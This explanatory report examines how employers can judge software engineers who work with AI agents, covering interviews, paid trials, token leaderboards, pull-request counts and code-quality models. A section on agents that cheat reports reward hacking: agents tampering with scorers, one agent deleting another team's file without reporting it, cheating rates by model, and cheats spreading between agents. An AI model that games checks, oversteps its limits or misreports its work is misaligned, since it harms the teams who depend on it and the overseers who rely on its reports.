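Elicit still bans AI from some rounds, including simple coding exercises and conversations about past projects. This fits Romaniuk's advice to announce the rule on AI in advance and match it to the ability the job requires. If the billing company needs someone who can repair payments when the agent fails, it could add a short, supervised debugging exercise without AI to a longer session that allows AI.

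### Asking candidates to explain and change their work

An employer can also let candidates use any tool and then question them about the result. Shen and Tamkin's quiz is some of the best evidence for this approach because it distinguished between people whose finished programs looked alike.

A useful interview can be as short as six and a half minutes. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes one of that length for an introductory university programming course. The teaching assistant hides the code and asks the student to describe the problem, then the solution, in plain English. Then they look at the code together, and the student explains what it does. An employer would need longer for a larger program but could keep the same order, since a candidate who has only read through the code may struggle to describe the plan behind it.

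A candidate can rehearse explaining a program by asking an AI tool to predict the interviewer's questions and memorising the answers. It is harder to prepare for a new requirement, such as refunds for clinics that charge in two currencies. The interviewer could ask which parts of the program would have to change and what might break, and then have the candidate make one of the changes. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) studies understanding in a related way, by having participants write code with or without AI and later answer questions about it with no outside help.

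In a remote interview, the candidate may still be reading answers from another screen. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes an interviewer who asked a senior candidate to explain an unfamiliar word that turned out not to exist. Few cheats will slip up so obviously, so questions about the code work best in person. The interviewer must also understand the code, which rules out many recruiters. Like any spoken test, these questions can underrate an engineer who understands the program but explains it badly.

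### Paying for trial work

A paid trial is the test most like the job, but few employers seem to rely on one. Only one of Mahmoud and colleagues' respondents described judging people on the job and ignoring earlier tests and portfolios.

Suppose the billing company pays each of the two finalists $4,000 a week for two weeks, $16,000 in all, and their salaries would differ by $40,000 a year. If the company correctly decides from the trial to hire the engineer with the lower salary, the saving covers the trial wages in about five months. If a single task like the refund exercise has a reliability between 0.2 and 0.5, and each finalist completes eight separate tasks during the trial, their average score has a reliability between 0.67 and 0.89.

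To get that reliability, the company has to give both finalists the same tasks, which is hard to do with work it needs now. Romaniuk recommends using copies of tasks the team has already finished, with customer data removed, and opposes using candidates' work in the product. The company can then compare the finalists' work with each other's and with what its own engineers did. Real tasks would show more about how the finalists deal with customers and with colleagues who need an answer today, but would make the comparison less even.

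A two-week trial favours engineers who learn an unfamiliar system quickly, and they may not be the ones who maintain it best in the third year. It also excludes many engineers who already have jobs, and it is too short to expose some problems. If one finalist's agent duplicates the tax calculation, the refunds will still be correct when the trial ends, because the tax rules won't change for another eight months.

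## Counting code, pull requests and AI usage

After a two-week trial, an employer can watch the engineer it hires for years, and much of the work leaves a record. The system that stores a company's code logs who changed which lines, and AI companies bill for every use of their models. An executive who cannot read code can still read the totals, but they were weak proxies for output even before engineers had AI, and AI has made several of them much easier to inflate.

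### What the common counts measure

A line count measures how much code an engineer adds or changes, regardless of its value. A commit is a set of changes that an engineer saves to the project's history, so the number of commits mostly reflects how often someone saves. The number of pull requests depends on how much work someone sends for review and how finely they divide it. Story points are a team's own estimates of how big each task is. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that an AI model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

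| Count | How an engineer can inflate it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Copy code instead of reusing it, or write more than the task needs | An agent can add thousands of lines in minutes |
| Commits | Save smaller changes more often | Very little, because this was always nearly free |
| Pull requests | Split one change into several | An agent can split the change and describe each part, but colleagues still have to review them all |
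| Story points | Estimate tasks as bigger than they are | Tasks that suit an agent earn points quickly |
| Tokens | Run agents on work that nobody needs | The engineer spends almost no effort, and the employer pays the bill |

A high count of lines or pull requests used to take work to produce. An idle engineer who wanted to match a colleague's 1,000 lines a month might have spent a couple of days copying code and making sure the program still ran. An agent can now do this for him in about an hour.

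Splitting work into smaller pieces was easy even before agents. Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck report in *Measuring developer productivity?* that some Uber managers set monthly targets after the company introduced a dashboard that counted code changes. Engineers met the targets easily by making each change smaller. The number of lines did not change much, but the load on the machines that test every change visibly increased.

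Teams can inflate story points, which are meant to account for differences in task size, because the people who estimate the tasks often earn the points. If a manager rewards points, a team can call every 3-point task a 5 and appear 67% faster without working any differently. Agents also make old estimates unreliable. A big change that follows an existing pattern may now take an hour, while a small fault that appears once a week may still take days to find.

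Unlike the other measures, token use costs the employer money. If two engineers deliver the same work, but one uses $200 of tokens a month and the other $1,500, the second engineer's tokens cost the company $15,600 more a year. High token use should therefore count against an engineer unless the extra spending produces something.

The practitioners Luo and Guo surveyed preferred to measure how effectively engineers use AI, how much time it saves, how complex their tasks are and how much checking they do. Most also wanted employers to combine several measures so that they would be harder to game. These preferences are sensible, but an employer can't simply read these measures off a dashboard, and people's own estimates of time saved are unreliable.

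### Why researchers advise against individual scores

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google, has shaped how software companies measure their work. Its best-known measures include how often a team releases software and how long a finished change takes to reach users. One engineer may write the change, another review it and a third release it, so these measures reflect the team's work. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) gives DORA's position on token counts, that "individual scores are harmful", and suggests counting by team, application or type of use instead. He also mentions reports of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to outdo their colleagues.

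The other framework, SPACE, comes from *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021). The name stands for five areas: satisfaction and well-being; performance; activity; communication and collaboration; and efficiency and flow. Lines, commits and pull requests all belong to activity, so a company that counts all three still measures only one of the five areas. Forsgren and colleagues recommend using measures from at least three areas, including at least one measure that asks developers about their experience.

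Forsgren and colleagues say that employers should never reward or penalise developers on activity alone. A busy month can mean that an engineer has good tools, or that she worked late to get around a bad system. An engineer may also have little effect on customers because a manager gave him an unimportant task. Counts leave out the time people spend training newcomers or helping a colleague who is stuck, and totals for a whole year penalise anyone who took parental leave. They therefore recommend reporting only anonymous results for teams, although developers can choose to study their own data.

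This advice is about improving teams, but an employer deciding whether one engineer can replace another needs to compare individuals. If the billing company had hired both finalists into one team, it could not have told from the team's results which of them contributed more.

### The dispute over McKinsey's method

In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey argued in *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* that companies could and should measure individuals as well. It pointed out that companies routinely measure sales and customer service, and that nearly every large company now depends on software. It also rejected the view that only trained engineers can assess other engineers.

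McKinsey proposed adding several measures to DORA and SPACE. One, contribution analysis, takes the tasks each person completes in the tracking system and adjusts them with a proprietary algorithm. Another scores people's skills against a standard list. A third divides working time into an "inner loop" of writing, building and testing code and an "outer loop" of tasks such as combining and releasing it. McKinsey wants developers to spend more time in the inner loop, and reports that top technology companies aim for up to 70% of developers' time there.

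McKinsey does not recommend simple counts, warning that developers whose employer counts commits may submit smaller changes more often. It also reports good early results from nearly 20 companies, including 20% to 30% fewer defects reported by customers. But it does not compare them with similar companies that did not use the method, and fewer defects across a company would not prove that the scores ranked its engineers correctly.

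In one of McKinsey's own examples, a company found that its most talented developers were spending what McKinsey calls excessive time on design sessions and coordination between teams, so it changed their jobs to let them write more code. That may have been the right decision, but if those sessions were preventing expensive mistakes, the developers' contribution scores could have risen while the value of their work fell.

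Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, and Beck, who created the software development method extreme programming, replied within weeks. They divide the work into four stages. Engineers put in effort, the effort produces things such as code and designs, customers change their behavior, and the company gains something, such as revenue. The early stages are easy to measure and game. At the last stage everyone wants the same thing, but it is nearly impossible to tell who contributed what. Orosz and Beck object that almost everything McKinsey added measures the first two stages.

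They do take the executives' complaint seriously. Beck remembers a meeting in which each sales leader gave a target, the amount sold, the reasons for any shortfall and a plan to fix it, while the engineers mostly listed the features they had finished. But sales figures can mislead too. Beck describes a star salesperson who held back deals that were ready to close in case they were needed for a later quota.

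Adding surveys, as SPACE recommends, does not remove the problem if the employer rewards favorable answers. Beck, who worked at Facebook for seven years, says its developer surveys were useful at first. The company then turned the answers into a score, and managers began to mention it in performance reviews. Eventually, some managers offered engineers a good review in return for a top survey score, and directors cut teams that scored badly.

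Beck concludes that nobody can measure an individual developer's productivity, and that once an employer ties money or status to a measure, they will never again get accurate data from it. He advises executives to trust their own judgement more and, before rewarding any number, to ask how a clever employee could inflate it. Orosz and Beck write that a hands-on manager can immediately name the best and worst performers, but they don't test this claim.

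Their evidence is a few stories from companies where they worked, and an employer that refuses to measure still has to set salaries. Still, they have the better case on ranking two engineers, because McKinsey offers no evidence that its scores put individuals in the right order. Counts are safer as a reason to ask questions than as a way to rank engineers. If an engineer's pull requests fall by half, the manager can find out whether the engineer is stuck, has been helping a colleague or has taken on a harder task.

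### What happens when employers reward only part of the job

Engineers do not have to cheat for a count to do damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A simple version of their model has an engineer who divides her time between coding and reviewing:

her benefit = *F* + *a* × (hours coding) + *b* × (hours reviewing) − *C*(total hours)

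Here *F* is her fixed salary, *a* and *b* are the extra rewards for an hour of coding and an hour of reviewing, and *C* is how much she dislikes working that many hours in total. Both tasks are equally tiring, so if *a* is larger than *b*, she gains *a* − *b* from every hour she moves from reviewing to coding, with no extra effort. She will therefore stop reviewing entirely and spend those hours coding.

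The employer can get both tasks done only if *a* equals *b*. If it cannot measure reviewing, *b* has to be zero, so *a* must be zero too, and the best it can do is pay a fixed salary. A fixed salary works because the model assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time.

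They give the example of teachers who, if their pay depends on test scores, may teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also use the model to explain why a newspaper may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

A reward in this sense can be a promotion or a better chance of surviving layoffs, so a count can distort work even if no bonus depends on it. Engineers are likely to drift gradually towards whatever the employer counts. The prediction that they will stop reviewing completely is too strong, because many of them care about their colleagues and the product.

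AI can make that drift much more harmful. Suppose two engineers, A and B, each work 40 hours a week and review each other's code. A spends 20 hours coding and 20 reviewing, while B spends 30 coding and 10 reviewing. Each produces one pull request per hour of coding, so A opens 20 a week and B opens 30. A review takes 15 minutes, so together they have time for 120 reviews, more than enough for all 50 pull requests.

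They then get an AI tool that triples the pull requests they produce but does not speed up reviewing. A now opens 60 a week and B opens 90. They still have time for only 120 reviews a week, so 30 of the 150 pull requests wait. Review is now the bottleneck, and A does two-thirds of it. But A's weekly pull request count, which used to be 10 below B's, is now 30 below.

| | Opened by A | Opened by B | Reviewed for A | Reviewed for B | Total reviewed |
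|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| With the tool | 60 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| With the tool, if A copies B's hours | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If the company counted only pull requests that have passed review, A would look even worse. A has time to review 80 of B's pull requests, while B has time to review only 40 of A's, so B would appear twice as productive, largely because A does more reviewing.

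If the company tells A to catch up, A can copy B and spend 30 hours coding and 10 reviewing. Each engineer then opens 90 pull requests, but together they have time for only 80 reviews, so the amount of finished work falls by a third. Before the tool, the same change would have raised finished work from 50 pull requests to 60. The number of pull requests opened rises in both cases, even though the change now hurts the team.

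The example assumes that every pull request is equally valuable and that AI does not help with reviewing, which it increasingly can. But the bottleneck is realistic, since Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents.

The company could reward reviews as well, but an engineer can approve a pull request in ten seconds without reading it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. This would be awkward here, because the engineers who write code in a system are often the best people to review changes to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can use rules in place of rewards. The company could require each engineer to review a waiting pull request before opening a new one. A and B could then finish about 136 pull requests a week, with about 46 hours of coding and 34 of reviewing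 between them.

### Ranking staff by tokens in 2026

In early 2026 several large technology companies ranked employees by how many AI tokens they used, and people began to call the pursuit of a high total "tokenmaxxing". Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that Microsoft had kept such a ranking since January. The top five included some of its most senior engineers, although people at that level had generally written little code, and the top twenty included vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings.

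At Meta, an employee used company data to build a ranking called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which Orosz estimated would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid much less. According to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the top user used about 281 billion tokens. That is roughly 400 times the average employee's use, and nobody has seriously suggested that programmers' output differs that much.

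Amazon's KiroRank ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking.

The companies differed in what they told staff about performance reviews. Amazon said that token figures would not count, but Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026) quotes an employee who told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it". Microsoft had begun asking some managers to evaluate employees on their use of its AI tools by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Huxiu reports that Meta's head of human resources told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a main focus of their 2026 reviews. Impact is not the same as a token count, but an anxious employee might still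 act as if tokens counted.

*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over Meta's decision in May to lay off about 8,000 people. The employees allege that Meta used token dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to dismiss, and that people on medical or parental leave could not build up a score. Meta replied that the claims lacked merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Forsgren and colleagues had warned five years earlier about the effect of parental leave on yearly totals.

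Some engineers inflated their counts without trying to win. One at Microsoft told Orosz that they did not want to be seen as using too little AI, so they asked it questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features to throw away, and used the agent for jobs that were faster by hand. At Salesforce, where employees could look up each other's spending, many developers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. Meta engineers described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and one engineer blamed some service failures on careless AI-written code.

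Meta's ranking came down in April, within days of the first press report about it. Orosz suspects the company had noticed how much waste the ranking caused. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald, and said the dashboard had never been an approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) lists Microsoft and Uber among the companies that also dropped or scaled back their rankings.

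Cost was another reason. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. A cap reduces waste, but it can also discourage engineers from using an agent when it would be worth the money.

### The case for counting usage

People are slow to change how they work, and some engineers will not find out what an agent can do unless someone pushes them to try it. Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised Amazon's ranking in Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, accepted this point. Conaway, who cites DORA's finding that about 30% of developers have little or no trust in what AI produces, agrees that a ranking can get hesitant developers to experiment and identify heavy users who have worked out something worth teaching others.

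Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result, so there should be "no limit" on such spending. This is one manager's impression of one engineer. Even if it is right, the engineer may have had more good uses for an agent because he was already the best. A weaker colleague could spend as much and produce very little.

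Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had a better experience. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users about what they were doing, so anyone who had wasted tokens risked an embarrassing conversation. The company later renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When someone's spending suddenly jumps, it now cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was deliberate. Thawar told Orosz that people with a high cost per token were often doing deeper work, so he learned more from them than from those who used the most tokens.

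Usage counts therefore seem most useful while people are learning a tool, provided that someone checks what the heavy users produce. Ankit Jain, a founder, told LeadDev that companies went wrong by managing performance with a measure meant to get people started. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation used tokens to measure the impact of AI, while 57% considered tokens ineffective for judging real value. Nine in ten developers also already use agents every week, so there are fewer people left to persuade to adopt them.

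### What these companies reward now

Amazon has explained its position in the most detail. In October 2026 it published a memo from its engineering leaders, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The leaders tell engineers that what matters is their effect on customers, the business and their teams. This fits the company's performance review, which asks employees to list their accomplishments, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

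But Amazon still counts. Its leaders call measures such as token use and code changes "deeply flawed", but they also write that these measures correlate well with the results that matter, and that it is appropriate for engineers to use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. An Amazon engineer who wants a promotion would be unwise to ignore the counts, although Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether they enter formal reviews or promotion decisions.

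The leaders give no figures for the correlation. They explain it partly by pointing to teams that have embraced AI and deliver more, but teams with more to deliver may also use more AI. A correlation across teams would not show which of two engineers on the same team is better. The correlation could also weaken as soon as engineers believe their careers depend on the count, as KiroRank showed.

Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. It has replaced token totals with "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. This is a clear improvement, because engineers would no longer gain by running an agent on a pointless task. But they could presumably still gain by shipping code that customers don't need, and someone who fixes a serious fault by hand might get no credit.

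Meta's emphasis on "AI-driven impact" has a similar weakness. If managers take the phrase literally, an engineer who solves a problem with AI will get more credit than one who solves the same problem without it. In an email quoted by LeadDev, Microsoft's executive vice-president Jay Parikh told staff to aim for results for customers and the business, not high token use. He also warned that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions. The email doesn't show that Microsoft's managers have stopped considering AI use in their evaluations.

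Amazon's advice to managers includes a more sensible use of the counts. Amazon asks them to look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why AI isn't helping, and at teams around the 90th to check whether heavy use has increased what they deliver. Engineers who get no benefit from the tools are supposed to tell their manager why, and Amazon's leaders say they will treat a good explanation as a sign of judgement. This works only if the manager knows the code well enough to tell a good explanation from an excuse.

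## Judging the quality of finished work and who produced it

Dashboard totals don't measure the quality of the work, so an employer may prefer to have someone judge the finished changes. But only part of a change's quality is visible when an engineer merges it. The rest becomes clear over months, usually while somebody else is working on the code, and by then it can be hard to tell whose decision caused a problem.

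### What shows at once and what shows late

Anyone can see within minutes whether the billing company's refund feature runs and passes its automatic tests. Other qualities take longer to judge. A defect may appear only in an unusual case, such as a refund on an invoice that a clinic has already cancelled. A security flaw might let one clinic open another's refunds by changing a number in the page's address, but it does no harm until somebody tries this. Code that is hard to change causes no extra work until someone has to change it, so the copied tax calculation looked fine for eight months.

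Agents do well on the qualities that show immediately because they can check them. An agent runs the tests, reads the error message, edits the code and tries again until everything passes. It gets no such feedback about future requirements, such as next year's tax rules. How easy the code will be to change depends partly on facts that only a colleague may know, like which rules change every year.

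Before agents, an engineer usually had to understand the system to get a difficult feature working, and that understanding also helped prevent later problems. Working code was therefore some evidence that the code would last. That evidence is probably weaker now, because an agent can get a feature working for someone who understands very little of it. But AI can also improve the qualities of code that only become apparent later. An engineer can ask an agent to look for duplicated code or to test fifty unusual kinds of refund, which few people had the patience to do by hand.

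### Whether other developers can extend AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a developer can build on code that someone else wrote with AI. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 of them using AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Another 75 developers then each received one of the finished programs at random and added a further feature without AI. About 95% of the participants were professionals.

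The developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for code written without AI. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs had nearly the same average CodeHealth score (8.49 with AI and 8.44 without). CodeHealth is an automatic score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it harder to work with.

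Other results favoured AI. In the first round, the median time was 30.7% shorter for developers using AI, and the estimated saving for habitual AI users was 55.9%. Code that habitual users had written with AI also scored about 0.1 points higher on CodeHealth after a second developer had worked on it. However, developers in the first round mostly chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the time savings could partly reflect differences between those who used it and those who didn't.

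The experiment found no sign that the time AI saves one developer is lost by the next, but it could have missed a moderate slowdown. Second developers who started from the code of someone with advanced Java skills were an estimated 28% faster than those who started from a beginner's code, though this difference could have been due to chance. Because completion times did not clearly separate a beginner's code from an advanced developer's, they are weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The CodeHealth score did detect the difference in skill, at 0.16 points. Borg works for CodeScene, the company behind that score.

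Only programs that passed the acceptance tests counted, and two-thirds of the people who signed up never submitted one, so the results probably exclude the worst code. Among the remaining programs, developers with AI more often introduced duplicated code (23% compared with 11%), which is the fault in the refund example. They also more often untangled a messy search function (72% compared with 46%).

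Adding one feature to a program of about 2,500 lines leaves little room for problems that build up over many changes. Borg and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which He and colleagues followed 806 GitHub projects and estimated the effect of adopting Cursor. The projects added code much faster, but code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checkers also rose substantially. He and colleagues concluded that the early gains tend to give way to a maintenance burden. Some of the extra warnings may come from having more code.

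These results can both be right. A developer who makes one careful change with AI may leave code that is as easy to extend as anyone's, while a project that accepts far more changes every month accumulates problems faster than people fix them. The slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found fit this explanation. An employer therefore has no good reason to mark down code just because AI helped write it, and more reason to look at how much each engineer merges and how carefully.

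### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that AI companies use to test their models. A solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. Four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and they did not know which solutions came from AI.

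The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or chance. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

The newest model in this comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a person would. Current agents would probably do better. But passing the tests also proved much less than it seemed to. That is a weakness of the tests, and a company may still be using the same tests after it has replaced its agents.

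Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and may reject another correct solution. This seems to have been the rarer error on SWE-bench Verified. When the maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected a solution.

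Tests are even weaker when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a partial refund never includes tax. It will write code that leaves out the tax and a test that expects no tax, so the test will pass. The billing company would learn more from tests written by someone who knew what clinics should receive and had not seen the code.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

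An agent can also pass a check by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

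The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
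| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates on 25 scenarios may not carry over to a company's own work. If they did, an engineer who merged 40 changes a month would have to catch about one cheat every three months with GPT-6.2 Astra and about three a month with Gemini 4 Neon. Two engineers who check their agents equally badly could therefore leave very different amounts of damage, and the one whose agent cheats more often would look like the worse engineer.

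An agent's instructions may also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

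Vaid's agents shared a record of each other's submissions. Agents at a company often read the same code, and if they pick up shortcuts from it in a similar way, shortcuts from one engineer's careless merge could spread into colleagues' work. The resulting faults would appear under the colleagues' names.

### A model trained on experts' ratings

A group at Stanford has tried to measure finished work directly, by training a model to predict how experts would rate it. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024) describes an early version. Ten Java experts, each with more than ten years' experience, read 70 commits by 18 authors and answered seven questions about each, including how many hours they would need to write the code, how hard the problem was and how maintainable the result was. The model measured features of each commit, including its size, complexity and how much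 its parts depended on each other, and learned which features went with which ratings.

| What the experts rated | Agreement among the ten experts | Model's correlation with their average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Experience of the author | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |

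The two high correlations are for estimated hours of work. The model was poor at predicting maintainability, the quality that takes longest to show. The test behind these correlations was also much easier than predicting ratings of code the model had never seen. The researchers left out one expert at a time and predicted that expert's ratings from the others', so the model had already learned from ratings of the same 70 commits.

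The experts' agreement on maintainability was low, even though the figure of 0.52 is for the average of all ten ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of only about 0.1 for a single expert's rating of maintainability, and about 0.3 for a single estimate of hours. By the same formula, a company would need more than thirty experts to rate the maintainability of one change with a reliability of 0.8. So it is unsurprising that the two colleagues who read the refund code could not agree on which version was better. One reviewer's opinion that code will be hard to maintain is a reason to look more closely, but it is not enough to decide which of two engineers writes better code.

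Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher in the group, says newer versions of its model were trained on millions of ratings by panels of 10 to 15 experts and match the panels well, though he gives no new correlation. The model adds up an engineer's or a team's output over time and separates rework, which changes recent code, from refactoring, which changes older code. In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), AI appeared to raise output by 30% to 40%, but by only 15% to 20% after he subtracted rework.

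*How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes a 350-person team in the four months before and after it adopted AI. The number of pull requests rose by 14%, but the model's estimate of code quality fell by 9%, rework grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, and effective output barely changed. An executive who saw only the pull request count would have reported a success. However, this is one team with no comparison group, so other changes in those months could explain the results.

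Rework is a useful warning sign, but it misses failures that take months to appear. If the tax rules change eight months after the refund feature goes live, the model would probably classify the repair as refactoring of old code or as new work. Some rework is also harmless, because a team may deliberately merge a rough first version and improve it the following week.

The model uses only the code's history, which doesn't record when an engineer persuades a customer that a simple report will do instead of a new feature, or notices a design mistake before anyone writes the code. Denisov-Blanch's group once described about 10% of the engineers in its data as "ghost engineers" who do almost no work. An engineer who spends the week reviewing and designing could look much the same from the code's history alone.

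Measuring work by the hours an expert would need also rewards unnecessarily long solutions. If one engineer's agent builds refunds with an elaborate set of new components and another engineer adds forty lines to the existing invoice code, experts will say the first version took longer to write. Denisov-Blanch accepts that output is a fair stand-in for value only if the company chooses the right things to build, engineering is its bottleneck, and it uses several measures and does not use them against staff.

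### Net output in hours

An employer that knows how much trouble each engineer's changes cause can subtract it from what they deliver:

net output = value of merged changes − time others spend reviewing − time others spend repairing

Suppose engineer A merges 40 changes in a month and engineer B merges 25, and each change is worth 4 hours of work. Each of A's changes takes an hour to review, and 30% of them later need 4 hours of repair by someone else. Each of B's changes takes half an hour to review, and 8% need the same repair.

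| Hours | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of merged changes | 160 | 100 |
| Review by colleagues | −40 | −12.5 |
| Repair by colleagues | −48 | −8 |
| Net output | 72 | 79.5 |

A merges 60% more changes, but B contributes more. The usual records don't show this, because the 88 hours that colleagues spend on A's work appear under the colleagues' names. If they submit the repairs as pull requests, A's faults also raise the team's total number of changes.

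The result also depends on when the company compares the engineers. If only half of the necessary repairs have been discovered by then, A has a net output of 96 hours and B has 83.5. A company that judges the month's work too soon will prefer the wrong engineer, and the error will be largest for the faults that take longest to appear.

B's lead is also fragile. If 25% of A's changes needed repair instead of 30%, A would be ahead by half an hour. Even if the true rates never changed, chance variation in the number of changes needing repair would put A ahead in about one month in three. The company should therefore combine several months of data before acting on a gap this small, and check that B did not have easier tasks.

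### Who contributed the judgement

The sum treats every change as one person's work, but the code's history records only who submitted it. Suppose the mid-level engineer's agent writes the whole refund feature, a reviewer spots the copied tax calculation, and the engineer tells the agent to remove it. The history will name the engineer as the author of sound work, although the reviewer made the most important decision. In interviews with Chen and colleagues, BNY Mellon's engineers named six things that matter to productivity with AI, including ownership of the work and ease of review, which a count of commits does not measure.

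Some companies log how many lines an AI tool wrote, but this count can't be used to divide the credit because it doesn't measure how much the engineer decided. A log would show mostly AI-written code for two of the participants in *Echoes of AI*. One, a developer with thirty years' experience who had not used Java for fifteen, let Cursor write nearly all the code and "hardly had to tamper with the code manually", but kept spotting poor or dead-end suggestions and sending the tool back to improve them. The other approved the AI's changes, asked it to fix any errors and felt "more like a product manager than a programmer".

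Experts can't reliably tell how experienced a programmer is from the code either. In the Stanford paper, a single expert's guess at the author's experience has a reliability of about 0.14, by the same calculation as for maintainability. That figure measures only how much experts agree, and they could agree and still be wrong. They were also reading code from 2024 or earlier, before agents could write code for a beginner in an experienced programmer's style.

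The code an engineer inherits also affects the result. Denisov-Blanch scored teams' existing code on its tests, documentation and general tidiness, and this experimental score accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much AI raised their productivity. He estimates that AI raises productivity by roughly 30% to 40% on simple tasks in new projects, but by only 0% to 10% on complex tasks in old ones. If the billing company puts one engineer on a new app and the other on its ten-year-old invoicing code, whichever engineer gets the new app may seem much better with AI.

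There may be no correct way to divide credit between an engineer and an agent. Suppose that in a day the agent alone would deliver 2 hours' worth of work, the engineer alone 3, and the two together 8. The engineer adds 6 hours to what the agent would deliver alone, and the agent adds 5 to what the engineer would deliver alone. These contributions add up to 11 hours, which is 3 more than the two deliver together.

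The billing company can avoid this problem when it compares two engineers who would use the same agent. If the other engineer and the agent would deliver 7 hours a day, the engineers differ by 1 hour a day, no matter how the company divides the rest between engineer and agent. That division matters when the agent fails or when the company considers running it without an engineer.

The reviewers' share is easier to find, because most systems keep every version of a pull request. The company can compare what an engineer first submitted with what the team merged and see who asked for each change. It can also take a random sample of each engineer's changes, record every repair to them for a year, and have someone who knows the code trace the cause. This is slow, and it takes good engineers away from other work. But a record of what went wrong and who fixed it depends less on taste than one reader's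 opinion of the code does.

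## Relying on ratings by managers and colleagues

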